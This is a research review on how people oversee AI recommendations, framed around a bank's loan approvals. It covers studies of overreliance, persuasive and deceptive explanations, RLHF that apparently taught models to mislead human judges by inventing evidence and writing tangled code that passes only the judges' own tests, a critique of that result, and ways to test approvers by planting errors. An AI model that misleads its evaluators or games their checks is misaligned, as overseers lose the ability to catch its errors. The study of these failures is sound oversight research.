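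The payslip check reveals only one kind of error, so it is worth less than a check that reveals any error. Suppose a quarter of the AI's wrong recommendations come from a wrong figure in the rationale. Under the same assumptions as before, the payslip check is worth 0.20 × 0.25 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the officer makes it. Assessing the whole file is worth 12 minutes but takes 20, so he accepts the "overall risk profile" without checking it. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the payslip check would be worth only 45 seconds, and he would skip that too.

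The approver is more likely to look at the payslip if it is already in front of him. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations and links to sources helped reduce overreliance, although few people inspected the evidence behind the links. The bank could instead show the relevant line of the payslip beside the claim.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's output. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted details, such as where a study took place or what it found, from news articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the extracted details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the detail was appropriate.

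The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time compared with the full article. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the article, but people with the explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected instead. A model that writes a rationale for its own recommendation has much the same task, which is to support a decision already made.

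An excerpt can leave out information the approver needs. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people working from retrieved passages were faster but more likely to miss key information, and they suggest using the full source for more complex questions. If the April payslip had confirmed the €2,400, the officer would have been right to accept that figure, but he still would not have seen the guarantor's letter further on in the file.

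## Rationales that are preferred or persuasive

A bank that wants better rationales might ask its officers which ones they prefer. Developers of language models do something similar on a larger scale when they train models on people's ratings. But raters who don't check a rationale can only judge how convincing it seems, so using their ratings will make rationales more convincing, whether or not they become more informative.

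### How selection can hide errors

Suppose the bank's model wrongly recommends declining an applicant and drafts four rationales. The bank shows the officer the draft that a panel of readers found most convincing. Each draft independently has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw that a reader would notice, such as a debt ratio that doesn't match the figures beside it.

If the bank picked a draft at random, the officer would see a noticeable flaw half the time. But the panel marks down drafts with noticeable flaws, so he sees one only if all four drafts have one, which happens about 6 per cent of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The recommendation is equally wrong in both cases, but he is much less likely to notice when the panel picks the draft.

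Selection can also improve the recommendations. Suppose two of the drafts say "decline" and two say "approve", and the panel has the file and enough time to read it. Panel members who check the drafts against the file will favour those with the right recommendation, so the bank's system becomes more accurate. The outcome depends largely on whether the people giving the ratings can tell which recommendations are right.

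### The formats that people prefer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared the formats people prefer with the formats that help them find errors. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats. They kept the 27 problems it got right in every format, then inserted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people from university classes each looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, and later voted for the format they found most helpful overall.

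| Format | Votes | Noticed a planted error | Picked the right step | Flagged a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked reasoning | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Step by step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several attempts and a majority answer | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
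| Template from similar problems | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

(The other five people saw no difference. The "noticed" and "flagged" columns include people who answered "I cannot determine", while the "right step" column counts only those who named a step.)

The plan got the most votes, but people who saw a plan often blamed the wrong step. People were much better at finding the error in plain step-by-step reasoning, and they raised fewer false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them verify an answer.

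The sample is too small to support every part of that conclusion. The plan beat step-by-step reasoning by only two votes. The largest gap in false alarms was between sub-questions (5 in 24) and step-by-step reasoning (2 in 26), and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The gap between plans and step-by-step reasoning in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance. Participants also judged some of the formats accurately. More of them chose step-by-step reasoning than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to detect.

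People noticed more than 90 per cent of the planted errors in every format, far more than approvers caught in most of the experiments described earlier. But the researchers had asked them to look for errors, an instruction that loan officers don't get with each file. The experiment therefore measures how well people can check a rationale, not whether they would do so unprompted. Flagging a correct solution is also closer to underreliance than to overreliance, so if the preferred formats did harm here, they did it by making people too suspicious.

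### Neutral, persuasive and propagandistic

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the rationales were meant to be. The 320 online participants read short profiles from one of two datasets and judged either whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o predicted the answer for each profile and was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and the prompt.

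One group saw only the predictions. The other three also saw an explanation, which the researchers had requested in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The explanations were roughly similar in length and appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping them. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

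One profile described a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than the threshold. The propagandistic explanation compared her degree to a sword and presented her short hours as a strategic choice. The neutral explanation used no persuasive language and acknowledged that she worked less than full-time. But it still explained away this evidence against the prediction by arguing that executives often receive bonuses and stock options.

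The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Neither prediction held up:

- **Accuracy:** there was no significant difference between the four conditions (p = 0.44).
- **Reliance:** people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.03). The increase with persuasive explanations was only marginally significant, and reliance tapered off with propaganda.

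Participants may have found the propaganda unconvincing. The result for neutral text matters more to a bank, which is unlikely to ask for propaganda. A neutral explanation was enough to make people follow the AI more often, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. The researchers interpret this as a loss of discernment, but they had not planned this analysis and report no significance test for it.

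How much discernment people lost depends on the size of the two increases. Suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and people who see only its predictions follow 85 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Each decision has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer.

| | Right ones followed | Wrong ones followed | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
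| Prediction alone | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | 71.5% |
| Both rise by 5 points | 90% | 65% | 0.90 | 73.5% |
| Wrong ones rise by 10 points | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | 72.0% |

If reliance on right and wrong predictions rose by the same number of percentage points, people would be slightly better at telling them apart, as measured by d′. In the bottom row, reliance on wrong predictions rises twice as much, and people are slightly worse at telling them apart than with predictions alone. Accuracy barely changes in either case, and an experiment with 80 people in each condition could easily miss a difference of two points. Explanations clearly increased reliance, with no detectable benefit. It is plausible but unproven that they also made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

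Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. About 30 per cent of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw only predictions or neutral explanations, compared with 23 per cent when they saw persuasive or propagandistic ones, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. People also took longest to decide after reading propaganda, although timing started only when the full text had appeared.

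GPT-4o was an old model by the time the paper appeared. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the style of the explanations changed in much the same way, but they didn't test the newer models' explanations on people. All the explanations supported the prediction the model had actually made, and the researchers didn't ask for arguments designed to deceive.

### False reasons

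Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues that did involve deception. According to its title, deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Unlike an honest writer, a deceptive one can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. This would explain the result, and it is a reason to doubt that approvers can judge a rationale by how persuasive they find it.

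A rationale can also give false reasons for a correct recommendation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group had no help. The others received the correct answer from GPT-4o, either alone, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make incorrect. For instance, the model might describe an Art Nouveau building as having features typical of Art Deco. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

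| Help received | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the AI's answer was always right, accuracy with help is the share of answers that people accepted. They accepted 92.5 per cent when the explanation was correct and still accepted 86 per cent when it was false, a statistically significant difference. People can therefore respond to the quality of an explanation, at least when they can look up the facts, as they could in this experiment by opening a description of the three styles at any time.

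Spitzer and colleagues report a "misinformation effect", in which false explanations leave people less able to do the task on their own. The evidence does not firmly establish this effect. People who had seen false explanations later scored nine points lower in accuracy than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference is significant only by the researchers' lenient standard (p = 0.085). Those who had seen false explanations also did about as well as people who had seen only answers, and better than people who had received no help.

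People's descriptions of the three styles at the end provide a little more evidence of lasting harm. A language model graded the descriptions, and people who had seen false explanations scored 54.6 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for those who had seen only answers (p = 0.046). The false-explanation group's score did not differ significantly from that of people who had no help.

The harm could matter more in a job than in a 15-minute experiment. Suppose the bank's model correctly declines a series of applicants because of their debts, but its rationales keep giving their short time in their jobs as the reason. The bank would see no errors in the recommendations, but the loan officer might learn to distrust anyone who has recently changed jobs, and he would be less able to catch an error when the model eventually made one.

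### Training on human approval

Selection can favour convincing errors even if nobody asks a model to deceive. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted scores. RLHF applies the same kind of selection as the bank's panel of readers, on a much larger scale.

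Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two sources of reward. One predicted how people would judge arguments in this task, and the other predicted which chatbot replies people generally prefer. For the programming task, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

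People then judged the outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
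| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after training, and people spent no less time on them. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

The arguments changed much as they had in the example of the four drafts. Before training, the reading model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. It invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the later inventions more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason for agreeing.

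### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this result but found problems in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training process cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the passage. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to reward it for doing so, so the main thing it could learn was persuasion.

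Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with general preferences. They restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, but had stayed near 50 in the original set-up.

When they went back to using the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it probably doesn't explain everything about the original result.

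Wen's team defends the design in a reply printed in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that training software commonly shortens texts and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

The second point applies to many approvers. If the bank's raters judge rationales without opening the file, the bank will train its model on much the same kind of reward as in the experiment. But the bank's model would have the file, whereas the experiment's model rarely had enough of the passage to find the answer. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

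The replication doesn't settle what happens to approvers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges. Their model still got 28 per cent of questions wrong, and those errors may or may not have become more convincing. Suppose people approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original experiment, 46.7 per cent before training and 70.2 per cent after it. Out of 1,000 answers:

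- before training: 510 wrong × 46.7% = 238 wrong answers approved
- after training: 280 wrong × 70.2% = 197 wrong answers approved

Fewer errors would get through in total, even though people would catch a smaller share of the model's errors. The bank might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it should not describe the result as better oversight, because the improvement would come entirely from the model.

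The programming result is less affected. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun that experiment. They also accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but they argue that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

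### When clear writing exposes errors

The programming experiment suggests that convincing rationales are not always harder to check, so a bank would not necessarily do better with clumsy ones. Before training, the model tended to divide its programs into small functions with separate jobs, so a reader could find the function that contained the mistake. After training, its incorrect programs had fewer such functions and more tangled logic. People gave up on following the code and relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

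Wen and colleagues give an example of two wrong programs for the same problem, one from before training and one from after. The earlier program was clearer, and people found it easier to reject. It passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests but failed the first test that a human evaluator tried. The later program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

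The comparison of six formats fits this pattern. Participants rated step-by-step reasoning the easiest to understand and also located planted errors in it most reliably. Readers who like a rationale because they can follow it may also find it easier to see where it goes wrong. Clarity therefore differs from the persuasive techniques in the other experiments, which make a conclusion more attractive without making it easier to check.

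Developers can also change what they reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The reward did not measure clarity, so the result supports training for checkable answers only indirectly.

A more direct approach would be to reward a rationale when it leads a reader to the right verdict. The bank could take recommendations that it already knows to be right or wrong and show them to readers with the model's rationales:

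| Recommendation | Reader's verdict | Reward for approval | Reward for a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Approves | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards differ only when the recommendation is wrong. The approval reward then favors hiding the mistake, while the other favors giving the income figure and the payslip it came from, because a reader who checks them will find the mistake. The model doesn't have to detect its own mistakes for this to work, as long as it learns that specific, traceable claims lead readers to better verdicts.

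The bank would need cases with known answers, and it rarely learns whether an applicant it declined would have repaid. But it can check whether a rationale's figures match the file and whether the recommendation follows the bank's own rules. So it could train the model to expose errors of those two kinds, though not errors of judgement about who will repay.

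## Changing the approval process so that approvers check

A bank that buys its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it to write rationales that are easier to check, but it can still change what the loan officer sees and when. Some of these changes are forms of *cognitive forcing*, designs that make people think before they can accept advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had left the main source of carbohydrates off its list of ingredients, although anyone could see it in the photograph.

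In one forcing design, people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they had to click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no help from the AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
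|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64 to 48 per cent. But people who never saw the wrong suggestion still did much better than either group with AI.

Forcing barely changed accuracy across all meals. People did better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse where it was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, though these figures are approximate because the researchers adjusted the averages statistically. A bank that used this design would catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its sound recommendations.

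Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that worked, and the ratings partly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to perform worse. But average trust and preference ratings were only slightly lower for the forcing designs, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Deciding first takes far longer. If a file takes 20 minutes to assess, the officer spends 20 minutes on every application and the recommendation saves him no time.

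Forcing doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones a bank most needs to reach.

### Who changes their mind

When the AI disagrees with the officer's first decision, the officer has to choose whether to switch. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Everyone made a first prediction on 15 cases, then saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. Some also saw which details had influenced the AI, shown by highlighting, a bar chart or text.

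People were right 65.5 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3 per cent of the time after, which made them about as accurate as the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong.

Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, though both estimates are very imprecise. Highlighting had no clear effect. The figure for text applies to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the same statistical model implies a factor of about 1.8.

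| People who saw a text explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The inexperienced group switched almost as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. In the wrong-AI column, their initial answers were correct, but the text led most of them to abandon those answers. Deciding first therefore doesn't protect an approver from a persuasive rationale. These are exploratory comparisons of small groups, and experienced users may have been more sceptical of everything.

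People who took longer over their first choice were less likely to switch, even though their first choices were no more accurate. About 65 per cent were correct whether people took under two seconds or over twenty. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people become attached to a choice they have thought about, so deciding first might increase underreliance. Every participant in this analysis decided first, so it can't show how much of the reluctance to switch comes from deciding first.

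The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction. Each time someone missed it, the AI had agreed with their first choice. Across the study, people spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't. If the loan officer and the AI both rely on the same out-of-date entry in a credit report, they will agree, and he will probably not read the rationale closely enough to notice the error.

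### Evidence on both sides and no recommendation

A more radical change is to remove the recommendation. Miller (2023) proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and called it *evaluative AI*. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which possibility to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. The loan officer might ask for evidence that the applicant will default, then for evidence that she will repay.

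*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) turned the proposal into a working method using *weight of evidence*, a measure of how strongly a fact favours one hypothesis over its opposite:

weight = log [probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false]

Suppose 30 per cent of past borrowers who defaulted had been in their jobs for under a year, compared with 15 per cent of those who repaid. The applicant's seven months in her job then have a weight of log 2, or +0.69, in favour of default. If 5 per cent of defaulters and 20 per cent of repayers had a guarantor, her guarantor has a weight of log ¼, or −1.39. The officer sees both weights, whereas a rationale for "decline" might have mentioned only the job. The weights can be added only if the facts are independent of each other. The bank also has repayment records only for people it lent to.

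In two experiments, people who used this method decided more accurately than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. They overrelied on the AI less but underrelied on it slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the method further and found no significant improvement in decisions. It added a group without AI and a group that saw both a recommendation and the evidence, and it showed evidence only to people who asked for it. Participants made little use of the evidence.

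Withholding the recommendation therefore prevents people from accepting it blindly, but does not ensure that they examine the remaining material. It also makes the officer the decision-maker, with the AI as a research assistant, and the bank gives up most of the time it hoped to save.

### Warnings and highlighted uncertainty

A warning is a much smaller change, since the recommendation and rationale stay on the screen. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three changes to advice from GPT-4o in an experiment with 400 people. One added a fixed reminder to verify the information. Another coloured the words the model had given a low probability. The third removed the final answer from the advice, so readers had to work it out from the argument.

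Each person answered two hard law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The researchers made half of the advice on the law school questions wrong. The table covers only the law school questions, and only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column gives discrimination (d′), calculated from the published rates.

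| Advice shown with | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and removing the answer made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the right advice, although that decrease wasn't statistically significant. When the AI is usually right, this combination would lead to fewer correct choices overall. For example, if the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, then at the rates in the table people would choose correctly whether to follow it about 62 times with nothing added and about 54 times with highlighting.

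Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice (p = 0.04). It didn't do so in the bean task, and with several comparisons in one experiment, a single result at that level could easily be luck. Participants saw the reminder on just four questions, but a loan officer would see it on every file, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people learn to ignore a permanent warning.

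Removing the final answer had a clearer drawback. For the beans, relative to their first estimate, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice as they did with nothing added. The share who followed good advice, counting any move towards it, fell from 91 to 67 per cent. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It also marks the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, which aren't necessarily the claims most likely to be false.

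### Judging an AI that is usually right

An approver who knows that the AI is usually right has good reason to expect each recommendation to be right, and may then read everything else with that expectation. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of whether extra help can overcome this tendency. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75 per cent of them, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

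In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one of which the AI had got wrong. They gave a first answer, questioned the AI for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half also read an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still significantly below the AI's 75.

People who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. A later, unplanned comparison found that the arguments helped when the AI was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right. This is the pattern a bank would want, but it needs confirming in a study designed to look for it.

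In 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's answer was wrong, people still ended up with the right one. In 20 of those 72, the AI had changed its position and argued for the right answer. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. With a more consistent model, people would have fewer contradictions to catch.

The second study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

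| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% |
| People with the AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| People who also had the research questions | 73% |
| People with online research and no AI (10 people) | 73% |

The 106 participants spent 20 minutes researching each question, roughly 1,700 hours in total, and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people found support for some of the answer's claims and counted it as support for the conclusion. Similarly, an officer could confirm that the applicant has been in her job for seven months and become surer that she will default.

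The lists of research questions may have failed because the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of them were likely to help. Bonuses didn't solve the problem either. Participants in the second wave earned an extra $15 for each right answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

Approvers' decisions can also serve as a second opinion, but only if they make them before seeing the AI's recommendation. A bank could accept the cases where the approver and the AI agree and send the rest to someone else. The ten people without AI were about as accurate as the AI. If their errors were unrelated to its errors, the two would agree on about 62 per cent of questions and be right on 89 per cent of those. In practice, agreement would be less reliable than that, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

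### How a bank could test its own process

None of these experiments involved loan officers, and the results vary enough between tasks that a bank should run its own test, using recommendations it knows to be right or wrong. Its approval records aren't enough because, as Lumbroso points out, a rubber stamp passes any check that covers only whether someone approved.

1. **Withhold the rationale at random.** For each file, the software decides by chance whether the officer sees the rationale or only the recommendation. Each officer works with both screens, so differences between officers don't distort the comparison.
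2. **Insert wrong recommendations.** The bank takes closed applications whose correct outcome under its own rules is certain, changes the identifying details, and pairs them with the wrong recommendation. The model that writes the real rationales also writes these. Past mistakes by the system make better test cases than invented ones, which may be unusually easy to spot.
3. **Keep the test away from applicants.** The software marks the inserted files where officers can't see the mark, and blocks any letter or payment. Officers know that tests occur but not when, and managers don't use the results to discipline individuals.
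4. **Record four outcomes.** As in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the bank counts approvals and rejections separately for right and wrong recommendations. To do this for genuine files, the bank needs a senior colleague to assess a random sample in full without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision.

Officers should also write down why they rejected a recommendation. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' departures from identical risk scores followed a racial pattern. The courts didn't require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and economists found the pattern only by analysing the cases together.

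Suppose the bank inserts 50 errors and the officers catch 30, a catch rate of 60 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.136

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Comparing the two screens is harder, because each gets only half of the errors and both estimates are uncertain:

| Errors inserted | Margin for the overall catch rate | Margin for the difference between screens |
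|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±27 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±14 points |
| 800 | ±3 points | ±7 points |

In a test with 50 errors, the bank might well see no significant difference even if a rationale cut the catch rate from 70 to 50 per cent. Even if officers caught all 50, they could still be missing about 6 per cent of such errors. The uncertainty is greater if a few officers handle most of the test files, since one careless officer would then affect many of the results.

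Fifty planted errors can still show whether officers catch most errors or hardly any, which may be more than the bank knows now. Finding 50 natural errors would take longer, because if the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the bank would have to investigate about 1,000 files in full. Officers who know about the test may be more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate is probably too high.

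### Fewer decisions, with more time for each

A bank that finds a low catch rate might conclude that people shouldn't review routine recommendations. Software could approve the clear cases, leaving the officer with fewer files and more time for each. Anthropic made this argument for its coding agent, whose automatic classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

Approvers might welcome the change. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on places where they expected the AI to be weak. These small workshops examined how the work felt, so they don't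 show which approach catches more errors.

Giving officers fewer files to review may help them catch more errors, depending on which files they get. Suppose a bank's officers review 800 recommendations, 40 of them wrong. With five minutes for each, they catch 30 per cent of the errors, or 12. If software handles 600 of the files, officers have 20 minutes for each of the other 200 and might catch 70 per cent of the errors in them.

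| Errors among the 200 files that officers see | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 10 of 40 (sorting no better than chance) | 7 |
| 18 of 40 | 13 |
| 30 of 40 | 21 |

The bank benefits only if the sorting sends more than about 43 per cent of the errors to officers (30 ÷ 70). Good sorting would also give officers more reason to check. With 30 errors in 200 files, 15 per cent of the recommendations they see are wrong, instead of 5 per cent. An officer who would spend an extra hour to avoid one wrong approval could then justify spending up to nine minutes on each check, instead of three.

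The 70 per cent figure is the weak point. The freelancers had 20 minutes per question and did no better than the AI. Sorting by difficulty also gives officers the unclear cases, where extra time is least likely to help.

Errors that the software makes with high confidence would pass without human review. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which people examine a system's results over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. A bank that automates its routine approvals would need systemic oversight, starting with a random sample of the automated files that someone assesses from scratch.
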